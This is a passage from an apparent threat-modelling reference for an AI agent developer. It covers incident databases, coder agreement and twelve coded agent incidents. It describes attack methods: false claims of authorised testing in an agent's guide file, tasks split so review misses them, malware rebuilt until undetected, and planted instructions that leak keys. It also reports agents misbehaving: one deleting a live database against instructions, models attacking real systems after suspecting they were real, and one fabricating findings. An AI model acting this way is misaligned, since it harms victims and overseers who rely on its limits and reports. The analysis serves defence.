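For the second hypothesis, Grofsky used cosine similarity. A program turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If a and b are the lists for two texts, then

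similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |a| is the length of the list when treated as an arrow. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means that the texts have the same meaning. Grofsky used 0.7 as a threshold.

Two texts can score as similar by this measure and still differ in meaning. "The reviewer approves the email before the agent sends it" and "the agent sends the email before the reviewer approves it" contain almost the same words, so they would probably score well above 0.7, but only the second describes a failure of oversight. The tool also produced about 33 threats for every one from the experts, which makes it more likely that some would resemble an expert's threat by chance.

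Agreement with experts has the same weakness as agreement with a catalogue, because a method gets no credit for finding a real threat that the experts overlooked. A match in ATT&CK doesn't show that the technique would work against the system in question. The 14.6% of threats without a match could include both the tool's worst mistakes and anything new it found.

None of the three hypotheses was about the share of threats a developer could use, though that share largely determines whether such a tool saves any work. The tool wrote over 500 threats per case study, and reading them at two minutes each would take about 18 hours. Today's models would probably write better threats than the models available to Grofsky did, but someone would still have to check them against the product.

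### Using a discussion and a method together

Open discussion can bring out knowledge that isn't in any catalogue. Someone who answers customers' emails may know that employees at small firms often share one login, so the developer can't tell which of them gave the agent an instruction. STRIDE's question about repudiation might bring this out, but only if someone who knows it is in the room. Some foresight methods go further and look for threats that nobody has recorded. In threatcasting, people from different fields imagine a harmful future and then work backwards to what could prevent it. Trials that score participants against a catalogue or experts' earlier answers can't measure this kind of discovery.

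None of these trials tested a grid of drivers, and most used students. The trials still give the developer good reason to think that its team will overlook many threats, with or without a list, and will underestimate how many it has missed. But they don't show that a team would find more threats in several weeks with a grid than in several weeks of discussion.

The developer can run a small trial of its own. One group discusses threats freely for a day without having seen the grid, and another group works through the grid for the same length of time. Somebody who took part in neither removes the invalid threats and counts how many appear on both lists. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping in the same way. If the groups find n₁ and n₂ valid threats, and m of these are on both lists, the estimated total is

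N = (n₁ × n₂) ÷ m

Suppose the discussion group finds 20 valid threats, the grid group finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The grid group found 12 of the discussion group's 20 threats, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all threats, the total is 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50. Together the groups found 20 + 30 − 12 = 38, so about 12 are still missing.

The estimate is probably too low, because threats that are easy for one group to find tend to be easy for the other, so the lists overlap more than they would by chance. It also leaves out threats that neither group could have thought of. With only one group using each method, a difference between the lists may come from the people rather than the method. Still, the estimate would give the developer a minimum number of missing threats that does not depend on anyone's impression of how complete the list is.

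The 8 threats that only the discussion group found are worth examining separately. If several of them depend on the same condition, and the grid doesn't include it, that condition may be a fifth driver.

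## Assembling incident records for a test

The developer can compare two groups' lists to see how much each group missed, but to learn whether the listed threats ever happen, it has to compare its scenarios with documented incidents. The second comparison measures the scenarios' coverage, which is the share of documented incidents that the scenarios describe in a way that would have been useful beforehand. The hosted agent has no incidents yet, so the developer has to use incidents involving other companies' agents, and the measured coverage depends heavily on which records it picks.

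### What each collection counts

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalogued 487 events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. They separate realised harm, in which a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrations that harm was possible. Realised harm accounts for 184 of the 487 records (38%). EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, counts as a demonstration because nobody documented a customer losing data. Each campaign gets one record however many victims it has, so attacks on thirty organisations can count the same as one deleted folder.

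The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) tracks published reports of attackers using AI. Miessler built it to learn how much attackers really use AI (*Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, 2026). By 17 November 2026 the site listed 289 attacks. AI ran 25 of them on its own and 67 semi-autonomously, and it assisted a human in the other 197. Many of those 197 are frauds that used a cloned voice or a faked video call and involved no agent, so the developer would start with the 92 attacks that AI ran fully or semi-autonomously.

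In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) coded 695 incidents in which something went wrong between an agent and the people using or encountering it. They used two public repositories, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, which also collects controversies. One repository would not have been enough, because of the incidents with "agent" in the title, 20 were in AIAAIC and 16 in the AI Incident Database, but only six were in both. Their definition of an agent is broad, and in 453 of the incidents the user took part at every step, often just by chatting with the system. The other 242 resemble the hosted agent's work.

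AI providers' own threat reports are a fourth source. Unlike journalists, providers can see what a user typed and what the agent did, so their reports can be detailed, as in Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts. But a provider sees only its own customers and reports only those it catches. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that such figures also depend on how much a company invests in detection, and include harm that it prevented. Developers' reports of their agents' misbehaviour come mostly from tests. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) covers 22 such incidents, drawn mainly from reports by developers and research institutes, and only one happened in ordinary use.

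The collections also copy from each other. The OECD's entry on the 2025 espionage campaign, *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025), consists of news articles, one of which repeats Anthropic's own estimate of the agent's share of the work. MIT's incident tracker uses a language model to relabel reports from the AI Incident Database. An incident that appears in three places may therefore come from a single announcement. In *AI Hacking Incidents*, 201 of the 289 attacks have only one independent publisher.

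### Which incidents reach the records

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harm and a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, keep a record of it and pass that record to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit its scope. If an embarrassing failure of a consumer product had a 90% chance of passing each filter, and a quiet theft from a company had a 60% chance, about 53% of the failures (0.9⁶) would reach the database, but only 5% of the thefts (0.6⁶). If both were equally common, the database would contain about eleven times as many embarrassing failures as thefts.

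These chances are invented, but the direction of the bias is fairly clear. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that databases built on news favour novel and emotive stories over technical ones, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that they overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. In the registry, one research website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted. Of those 336 records, 24% report realised harm. That share would rise to 31% without the website and to 40% without the ten largest sources.

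Among the same 336 records, the share with realised harm rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous agents. It would be easy to conclude that autonomy makes agents several times more dangerous. But Kumar and colleagues also recorded how each case became public, and this accounts for much of the difference:

| How the case became public | Assistants: realised harm | Fully autonomous agents: realised harm |
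|---|---|---|
| Attack seen in the wild | 2 of 3 | 17 of 17 |
| Failure without an attacker | 4 of 4 | 13 of 16 |
| Flaw disclosed responsibly | 1 of 57 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 1 of 6 |
| All | 7 of 83 (8%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

Researchers found most of the flaws in assistants before anyone suffered harm, so 76 of the 83 cases are disclosures or demonstrations. For fully autonomous agents, the figure is 26 of 59. Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the shares for the full registry as if every group had the same mix of routes to publication. The shares were then 42% for assistants, 34% for semi-autonomous agents and 45% for fully autonomous agents. Autonomy may still make harm more likely, but a collection of incidents can't show this because it leaves out the agents that caused no incidents.

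A similar bias affects the oversight driver. If a supervisor stops an agent after two minutes and nothing is lost, the event usually goes unreported. Documented incidents will therefore include too few cases of fast oversight, and their scarcity does not prove that fast oversight always works.

Researchers can check a sample of the records their searches passed over, though not incidents that never reached a repository. Wang, Zhu and colleagues checked a random sample of 280 such records and found 23 that belonged in the study, or 8.2%. Their searches had passed over 2,775 records in all, so they probably missed about 230 incidents, with a plausible range of 150 to 330. The 695 they found would then be about three quarters of what the repositories hold. All 23 fitted the existing categories, which suggests that the categories cover the other missed incidents too.

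The share of incidents that involve an attacker also depends on the collection. All the entries in *AI Hacking Incidents* do, but *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found no attacker in 62 of 72 agent incidents with real-world harm. Suppose the developer's scenarios cover 90% of accidents and 40% of attacks. They would cover 80% of a collection with four accidents for every attack, but 50% of one with four attacks for every accident. The developer should report coverage separately for each level of user intent, because the combined figure depends on the mix of incidents in the collection as well as on the scenarios.

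### Drivers missing from the records

Even a representative collection would be hard to use, because few incident reports describe the conditions that the developer's drivers measure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases lack activity logs and details of the system and its tools.

The registry has a field for tool access, but its value is "unknown" in all 487 records, so Kumar and colleagues left tool privilege out of their analysis. They did record the type of system, such as a coding agent or a browser agent, but systems of the same type can have different access. One coding agent may be confined to a test folder while another can change a company's live database.

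Autonomy is the nearest substitute for oversight latency. Wang, Zhu and colleagues wanted finer levels of autonomy but found the reports too inconsistent to support more than two, low and high. Their high level includes both a user who approves a plan before the agent starts and one who sees only a summary afterwards. Their levels also describe the user's own involvement, which is deliberately left out of the latency driver. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, came closer by recording what stopped the system in 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database, and found that nothing did in 972 of them (80%). But that study doesn't count a shutdown after the harm is complete as a stop, so "no stop" covers people who noticed a day late as well as those who could never have noticed.

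Developers' own reports are only somewhat better. Bouke found that most reports of incidents during evaluations give no detection date. In one that does, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government portal, and the incident was detected 54 days later.

Target hardening is also hard to determine from incident records. For 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources contain no information on how safeguards performed. Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026), a live timeline of agents that exceeded their mandate, classifies how the agents first gained access. This can hint at how hardened the target was, since a default password suggests a weak target, but a stolen password could work against almost any target.

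User intent is the easiest driver to recover from incident records, although it is the hardest to observe while an agent is running. The registry has separate categories for misuse, planted instructions and actions without an adversary, but telling a careless user from a careful one requires a closer reading of the sources.

### A protocol for the test

The developer therefore has to go back to the original reports and code the four drivers itself. That leaves a lot of room for judgement, and a team that wants its scenarios to do well will tend to find matches. The following steps limit this:

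1. Fix the drivers, their criteria, the scenarios and the rule for what counts as a match, and store a dated copy that nobody can change. Perez developed the coding questions on 80 incidents, set those aside, and fixed the questions before coding another 1,400. The rules for settling disagreements came later, after a preview of 200 incidents, which is less strict.
2. Test only on incidents that became public after that date. The espionage campaign cannot count, because the developer added a configuration specifically to match it. If a language model helped to write the scenarios, the incidents also have to be newer than its training data. Reports can take months to reach a database, so the developer should search again later.
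3. Merge reports of the same event and read the most detailed source. When Wang, Alam and colleagues checked 253 agent incidents in this way, 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Sources contradicted another two, and seven remained unconfirmed. A wrong date could put an incident on the wrong side of the cut-off.
4. Have two people code every incident without seeing each other's answers or the scenarios. The registry's second reviewer could see the first one's labels, so Kumar and colleagues reported no measure of agreement. Wang, Zhu and colleagues had two people code 139 incidents independently and then divided the other 556 between them. With a few dozen new incidents, the developer can afford to have both people code all of them.
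5. Write "unknown" when the source doesn't settle a level, and report a range. If 20 of 40 incidents match a scenario, 8 do not, and 12 have too many unknowns to tell, coverage lies between 50% and 80%. Leaving out the 12 would give 71%, which looks more precise than it is.
6. Report how often the coders agreed on each driver before they discussed their differences.

The range in step 5 may be too wide to be useful. Even then, the developer would learn that public records cannot yet test these drivers, however good the scenarios are. It could then ask the companies involved for the missing details, or use its own incidents after it releases the agent.

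### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two coders will sometimes agree by luck, particularly if one answer is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If Pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and Pₑ the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders read 100 incidents and decide for each whether anyone other than the requester could have stopped the agent within an hour. Both answer yes for 10 incidents and no for 75. The first coder alone answers yes for 5, and the second alone for 10. They agree on 85 incidents, so Pₒ is 0.85. The first coder said yes 15% of the time and the second 20%, so chance alone would produce agreement of

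Pₑ = 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.71

and κ = (0.85 − 0.71) ÷ (1 − 0.71) = 0.48. The coders achieved about half of the agreement that chance left available.

Kappa can be very low for a rare category even when annotators agree on almost every record. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two annotators labelled how organisations responded to 300 incidents. They agreed on 97% of the records about whether the response included court or police action, and on the same share about whether it included protections against conflicts of interest, but kappa was 0.91 for the first label and 0.17 for the second. Both annotators found court or police action in 50 records, and only one did in another 8. Both found protections against conflicts of interest in one record, and only one did in another 9. Almost all of their agreement about conflicts of interest therefore came from records where neither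 chose the label. The developer should publish the raw counts along with kappa, especially for "hardened and actively monitored", which will probably be rare.

| Study | What the coders judged | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | Low or high autonomy | Not given | 0.95 |
| | Twelve kinds of failure | Not given | 0.74 to 0.93 |
| Wang, Alam and colleagues | Labels such as setting and root cause | Not given | 0.65 to 0.88 |
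| Bouke | Whether several agents coordinated | 86% | 0.74 |
| | Whether the agent stopped safely | 77% | 0.62 |
| | Whether the task was possible within the agent's limits | 55% | 0.33 |
| Perez | Whether AI was central to the harm | 91% | 0.47 |
| | What stopped the system | 80% | 0.46 |
| | Whether a stop was feasible | 60% | 0.32 |

These figures are not strictly comparable, because kappa depends on the number of categories and how common each one is. Still, the two lowest both come from questions about what could have happened, while questions about what did happen mostly have higher values. Oversight latency is also about what could have happened, so the developer should expect its coders to disagree about it more than about intent. They would probably agree more often if they recorded the times the source gives for the action, its detection and the stop before choosing a level. Bouke's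 coders disagreed about feasibility mostly because one of them inferred an answer where the other wrote "unknown". A rule to write "unknown" whenever the source does not state the answer would remove many of these disagreements.

Coders agreed almost perfectly on autonomy (0.95), which had only two broad bands. The developer could get a similar figure by merging its four levels of latency into two, but it would no longer distinguish an alert that staff read the next day from one that nobody ever reads. A weighted kappa is a better option because it keeps all four levels and penalises disagreements between neighbouring levels less.

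Two coders can also agree and both be wrong. Perez used two language models from rival companies as coders, then re-examined 24 incidents they had agreed on and changed the coding of five. Perez deliberately chose difficult or serious cases, so the error rate across all the incidents is probably lower than one in five. If the developer uses models as coders, a person should check some of the cases the models agree on, starting with those that count as matches.

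## What the four drivers cover and what they miss

Nearly every incident will fall into exactly one configuration of the developer's grid, because the developer chose the levels to cover every case. This fit is therefore weak evidence that the grid helps prevent incidents. Sorting incidents by weekday and month would also put each one in exactly one of 7 × 12 = 84 boxes, but it wouldn't show anyone how to prevent another.

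Partial matches are also guaranteed, because the sixteen configurations in the covering set contain every possible pair of levels. Any incident that fits the grid therefore shares at least two levels with one of them. A team that counted two shared levels as a match would report perfect coverage whatever incidents occurred.

Three stricter questions can have disappointing answers:

1. Do incidents that need different safeguards land in different configurations?
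2. Does any of the sixteen scenarios have the same four levels as the incident?
3. Do the drivers leave out a fact that decided what happened?

### Twelve incidents

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month. The criminal put a false claim of authorised security testing in the file that guides the agent, so the claim applied to every session. The agent also studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, which was sometimes more than $500,000. One person could do the work of a criminal team with little more than an agent and a false claim of authorisation.

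The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign told a similar story, but it also divided its attacks into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Such an attack is hard to recognise by checking one request at a time. In one of Anthropic's examples, the agent worked for one to four hours before a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage. The agent also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up data, so the attackers had to verify its results.

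Four more cases come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, so they are not typical misuse.

- A group linked to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware, and rebuilt the malware until they no longer did. Defences that rely on recognising known malware may therefore lose their value much faster than before.
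- Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, stole their victims' keys to AI services. They ran further attacks on one of these keys for about three weeks. The developer would have seen an honest customer's account.
- A Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated evaluation sandbox, which then handed over the keys it held. The same criminal went on to attack about thirty AI companies in four days. Hijacking somebody else's agent can supply the means for a larger campaign.
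- A French advertising agency used Claude to write for about 70 fake news websites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic removed the account before the sites had built much of an audience. There was no computer system to break into.

Google reported two attacks that needed little or no human direction. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes an attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud and assembled a team of agents there. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, and their traffic came from the victim's own addresses and looked legitimate. The other attack used exploit_agent, the system Google reported in November 2026. According to Otto, it compared software before and after each security update, inferred which flaw the update fixed, and attacked automatically. An update can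 therefore help attackers find targets that have not installed it.

The AI company Perplexity disclosed in December 2026 that an agent had spent two weeks trying to steal credentials for cloud and AI services. According to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026), the attacker used more than 40 disposable accounts, so that no single account showed the full extent of the activity. Perplexity blocked every attempt. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* that the same operation stole secrets from two other companies. The target's defences seem to have mattered a great deal, although nobody has published how the other two were defended.

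Kumar and colleagues' registry of agent incidents includes two cases from 2025. In June, researchers used a crafted email to demonstrate EchoLeak, a flaw that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. In July, without being attacked or hijacked, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything.

In the last case, Claude models under test broke into the systems of three real organisations, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. According to Alspach's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (2026), one model entered a live database, another published a malicious software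 package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that a search of 141,006 runs found six that were affected.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search had missed a set of test records. A much wider search of roughly 481 million records found no other case as serious. An agent can evidently do real damage without a malicious user, and the people responsible for the agent may not notice for months.

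### The coding

None of the sources uses the grid's levels, so the coding in this table is this reference's own. The tool access level is based on the most powerful tool that the sources show in use. A question mark means the sources don't give enough information to determine the level.

| Incident | Tool access | Oversight latency | User intent | Target hardening | Among the sixteen? | Decisive fact left out |
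|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion | Outside systems | Hours or days | Malicious | ? | No | None |
| 2025 espionage campaign | Outside systems | Hours or days | Malicious | ? | No | Orchestration: each task looked legitimate |
| Russian-linked espionage | Outside systems | Hours or days | Malicious | ? | No | Orchestration: agents rebuilt detected malware |
| ShinyHunters-linked thefts | Outside systems | Hours or days | Malicious | ? | No | The attackers used stolen keys |
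| Six-hour credential theft | Outside systems | ? | Malicious | ? | Perhaps 16 | The attack ran from a victim's cloud |
| exploit_agent | Outside systems | Not beforehand | Malicious | Weak or ordinary | Perhaps 16 | Orchestration: no person took part |
| Attack on Perplexity | Outside systems | ? | Malicious | Ordinary or hardened | Perhaps 16 | Orchestration: the work was spread over many accounts |
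| Evaluation sandbox | Outside systems | ? | Hijacked | ? | Perhaps 3 or 11 | The agent held keys while reading untrusted text |
| Copilot email flaw | Outside systems | Not beforehand | Hijacked | ? | Perhaps 11 | The agent had private data while reading untrusted text |
| Replit's deleted database | Own systems | Not beforehand | Benign or careless | ? | Perhaps 10 or 13 | The agent ignored an instruction |
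| Break-ins under test | Outside systems | Hours or days, or never | Careless | ? | No | The agent treated real systems as simulated |
| Fake news websites | Reading outside content | Hours or days | Malicious | No level fits | No | The harm depended on readers |

Some of these choices are debatable. The fake news operation may have had no tool for fetching articles, but its operators gave Claude other people's articles to rewrite, and pasted material counts as outside content. The break-ins during testing count as careless because the testers meant no harm but gave the models more access than they intended.

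The criterion for weak hardening in exploit_agent is too vague. A target that has not installed an update has left a known flaw open, but perhaps only for a few hours. The developer should add a deadline, such as a week after the update comes out.

Tool access is settled in all twelve cases, intent in eleven, latency in five and hardening in none. These sources therefore can't show whether hardening is a useful driver, although Perplexity's experience suggests that it is.

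**Different safeguards.** Five of the twelve incidents pass this test: the two hijackings, the deleted database, the break-ins under test and the fake news websites. The two hijackings share their known levels, but they pass because they need the same safeguard, which is to keep keys and private data away from an agent that reads untrusted text. The other seven incidents all involve a malicious user and an agent that acts on outside systems. They fail because they need quite different safeguards but don't differ on any level that the sources settle. For example, requiring proof of the target's permission might have stopped the extortion, the espionage campaign needed a safeguard that links related tasks, and cancelling the stolen keys would have cut off the ShinyHunters-linked attackers' access.

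Of the twelve incidents, six might match one of the sixteen scenarios and six do not. Coverage is therefore between 0 and 50%, without checking whether the attack path is also right. The sixteen scenarios make up 9% of the 171 possible configurations, so if incidents were spread evenly over the grid, about one of the twelve would match by chance.

The configuration that the developer added for the 2025 espionage campaign does better, since it could also describe six other incidents, as many as all sixteen could. Those incidents were already public, so the configuration did not predict them, but the result suggests that the developer should write several scenarios for this part of the grid, each with a different attack path.

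The four drivers leave out a decisive fact in eleven of the twelve incidents. The exception is the data extortion, in which a malicious user with a powerful agent had weeks before anyone intervened. The user's false claim of permission belongs in the attack path, where the developer already records such claims.

### Orchestration

Orchestration is the decisive omission in four of the incidents. The developer had decided to add it as a driver if incidents kept differing in ways that the other four did not capture, and they have. Three levels would be enough to begin with:

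- A person directs each step.
- A person approves the main stages or chooses the targets.
- No person takes part once the attack has started.

The data extortion probably belongs at the first level, the espionage campaign at the second and exploit_agent at the third, so the new driver would distinguish three incidents that the present grid does not. The developer had also assumed that customers would have to build their own orchestration software. That is less true now. The attacker who targeted Perplexity used CAIRN, an open-source program that anyone can download.

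Anthropic treats autonomy and harm as separate, and notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious cases, so the levels should not be used to measure severity. Orchestration matters because it changes which safeguard works. Staff who review single conversations may well catch a criminal who directs each step, but they would need to connect many conversations to recognise the espionage campaign.

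A fifth driver with three levels would triple the grid from 192 configurations to 576. The covering set could still have sixteen members, because the new driver fits into the same table without new rows.

### Stolen accounts and keys

The developer had included how an attacker gets access to the agent in the attack path. The newer cases are a reason to reconsider that choice. Besides the ShinyHunters-linked thefts, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen keys, and mixed the attack traffic with that of the keys' owners. Anthropic says a stolen key gives attackers something to sell, computing that somebody else pays for, and cover for their activity.

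When someone misuses a stolen account, an identity check will show an honest customer, as it does when a stranger hijacks an agent. But the customer didn't make the requests, so they may notice an unexpected bill and cancel the key. The developer should therefore add "malicious, through an honest customer's account" as a level of user intent.

This level would catch the ShinyHunters-linked thefts. It might not catch the six-hour credential theft, because the attacker had taken over a company's cloud and it is unclear whose AI account ran the agents. Cloud providers and their customers are better placed than an agent's developer to notice that kind of theft, so the theft can stay in the attack path.

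### Harm to a victim's customers

A ShinyHunters affiliate broke into one software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of the provider's customers. The Russian-linked group broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach particular guests. The attackers did not have to get past the customers' own defences, however good those may have been.

A driver for this would fail one of the developer's original tests, because the number of people harmed is part of the outcome. It would also be hard to set in advance, since a provider's customers change all the time. STPA and attack trees handle this better. An STPA analyst can include the target's customers among the people who might suffer a loss, then ask what would still protect them if the provider failed. An attack tree can start from the goal of reaching a hotel guest, with the Wi-Fi company as one branch.

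The target hardening driver still needs a rule for such cases. The simplest is to code the defences of the first outside system the agent enters and list in the attack path everyone who depends on that system.

### Agents that misjudge whether a test is real

When Claude broke into systems during testing, it had been given wrong information about where it was. This was only part of the problem, because Open Magazine's *Claude Found the Internet* reports that an older model kept attacking after it suspected the target was real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents disclosed that summer partly to poor operational security, and partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

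Better isolation would have prevented the break-ins at Anthropic's evaluation partner, but not a related incident at the UK's AI Security Institute. Testers there had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

An attacker can exploit the same weakness by lying. The criminal in the extortion case and the group behind the espionage campaign both claimed to be doing authorised security tests. Like the tester's mistake, this lie leads an agent to act as though it has permission when it does not.

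A model's conclusions about its situation should not be a driver. The developer can't observe them before release, so two people would rarely agree on the level. STPA suits the problem better, since analysts use it to examine what information a controller has and why that information might be wrong. For each step of an attack path, the team can ask what the agent relies on as evidence of permission, and whether it stops when that evidence turns out to be false. The developer can test whether the agent stops by planting signs, in a sealed environment, that a supposedly simulated target is real.

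### Harm without a computer target

The fake news websites are the only incident that does not fit in the grid. The developer had stretched hardening to cover victims of fraud, but there is no obvious equivalent for people who read a false article.

The developer should add a fourth level to target hardening, "no computer target", so that a team working through the grid has to consider propaganda. The team still couldn't use the level to estimate harm, which depends on whether the articles reach anyone. Anthropic rates reach on the six-category Breakout Scale. The fake news websites were in category two because nothing spread beyond the operation's own sites and accounts. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic, who also used Claude to write political content, reached category four because a radio station broadcast it every day. The attack path should therefore include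 the distribution channel.

With all three additions, the grid would have 5 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 960 configurations, five times as many as before. A covering set would need at least 20 of them, because intent would have five levels and three of the other drivers have four each. The developer would have to judge more pairs but would not have to write many more scenarios.

### Failures without an attacker

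The deleted database at Replit shows a different weakness. The customer lost the database even though nobody had threatened it. The case might match configuration 13, one of the benign configurations that the developer had first kept only for comparison.

Constructed tests can have the same blind spot. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark that tests whether agents follow planted instructions. InjecAgent combines 17 tools that a user might need with 62 attacks, which makes 1,054 cases. They sorted the cases by the kind of product that each most resembles:

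| Attack surface | Number of InjecAgent cases |
|---|---|
| Coding agents | 186 |
| Browser agents | 434 |
| Assistants for companies | 434 |
| Nine other surfaces | 0 |

The nine empty surfaces include agent memory, add-on skills and multi-agent systems. All 1,054 cases involve an attacker, whereas the registry contains 92 failures without one, 87 of which did real harm. Some agents ran destructive commands, and others published things without being asked.

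All of InjecAgent's cases would have a hijacked agent in the developer's grid, so they could occupy at most 36 of the 171 possible configurations. The sixteen scenarios are broader, because half of them have no attacker. But unlike the configurations, which are only descriptions, InjecAgent's cases can be run as tests.

The comparison is slightly unfair to InjecAgent, which is meant to test planted instructions. It also involves only one benchmark, and Kumar and colleagues mention another, AgentHarm, that covers harmful requests from users. They do not use the number of records on a surface to decide how many tests it needs, because the registry reflects what people publish. The comparison is still good evidence that a large number of test cases can leave out whole kinds of failure.

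To cover this without a new driver, the developer should also write scenarios for the benign configurations and ask in each one what happens if the agent does something the customer has forbidden.

### What other methods would have caught

The table below applies the same test to STRIDE, ATT&CK and STPA. A method gets a "yes" if one of its categories or questions leads directly to the decisive fact, which for the data extortion is the false claim of permission. These judgements are also this reference's own.

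| Decisive fact | Incidents | STRIDE | ATT&CK | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 4 | No | No | Yes |
| Stolen keys or a stolen cloud | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Untrusted text alongside keys or private data | 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| A false claim of permission | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| The agent ignored an instruction | 1 | No | No | Yes |
| The agent treated real systems as simulated | 1 | No | No | Yes |
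| The harm depended on readers | 1 | No | No | Yes |
| **Total** | **12** | **5** | **2** | **12** |

STRIDE works best where somebody pretends to be someone else or gains permissions they should not have. The two hijackings fall under elevation of privilege, if the analyst follows the data from one component to the next. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) shows that a method based on a system diagram can find such flaws. The security firm divided Perplexity's AI browser into two zones, the user's machine and Perplexity's servers, and looked at how the agent's tools move data between them. It found ways an attacker might use planted instructions to steal private data from websites where the user was logged in. Researchers had described planted instructions since 2023, so the analysts knew what kind of flaw to look for.

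ATT&CK is more useful than its low score suggests. It describes individual steps well, and ThreatRoundup's *One Prompt, 276 Tasks* (2026) matches one of the attempts on Perplexity to an existing technique for stealing cloud credentials. Anthropic found that none of the cyber operations in its September report depended on an entirely new technique. A developer could therefore have used the catalogue to list most of the steps in advance, but would not have learned from it that one person could carry them out against dozens of victims at once.

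The developer has reason to doubt STPA's perfect score, because STPA's questions are so general that an analyst who already knows the answer can nearly always find a question that leads to it. For example, "Why might staff with correct information act wrongly?" fits almost any failure of oversight, much as a complete grid has a place for almost any incident. STPA also produces long lists, and a team may not act on the 180th scenario even if it turns out to be right.

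A fairer comparison would limit every method to the same number of scenarios and test them against new incidents. Until someone does that, the table is better evidence of where STRIDE and ATT&CK have gaps than of how good STPA is.

### The effect of hindsight

Hindsight affects the coding as well as the comparison. The levels are supposed to describe conditions before an incident, but the Copilot email flaw has the top level of tool access because the data left the customer's systems. Before June 2025, most people would probably have chosen the second level, because they would have seen Copilot reading an email as reading outside content. The incident would then have resembled configuration 15 instead of 11.

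It can also make a scenario look like a prediction. The developer's scenario of the stolen customer records closely resembles the 2025 extortion case, but the case was public long before anyone wrote the scenario. A proper test would require scenarios written before the incidents were reported, and none of the twelve incidents meets that condition.

The list of decisive facts has the same problem. Incident reports emphasise whatever turned out to matter, so a reader can easily pick out one fact and call it decisive. Before the incident, a team would have had to pick that fact from dozens that looked equally important. Finding a missing fact in eleven of twelve incidents therefore doesn't mean that the developer needs eleven changes. The case for adding orchestration is strongest because it recurs in four incidents that three different companies reported. The other two additions rest on one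 or two incidents each, so the developer should be more willing to drop them.

The developer can measure part of this effect by having two people code the Copilot email flaw. One, who has not read about the flaw, works from product documents written before June 2025, and the other works from the later reports. If they choose different levels, either hindsight influenced the second coder or the older documents left out something the developer should ask about its own agent.

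## Ranking, using and revising the scenarios

The developer now has the sixteen scenarios of the covering set, the one it added for the 2025 espionage campaign, and perhaps a few more. It can't build safeguards against all of them before release, so it has to decide which to work on first.

### Expected annual loss

A common way to rank scenarios is by the loss they cause in an average year:

expected annual loss = attempts per year × chance of success × average loss per success

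The first two factors give FAIR's loss frequency, and the third gives the cost of each loss. The table compares two scenarios. In one, a criminal group uses the agent to steal a retailer's customer records. In the other, a stranger plants an instruction that makes an honest customer's agent email files to the stranger. All the numbers are invented, and each range in brackets is meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value.

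| | Stolen customer records | Hijacked mail account |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 20 (5 to 80) | 10,000 (2,500 to 40,000) |
| Chance of success | 20% (10 to 40%) | 0.1% (0.025 to 0.4%) |
| Average loss per success | $2 million ($0.5 to 8 million) | $100,000 ($50,000 to 200,000) |
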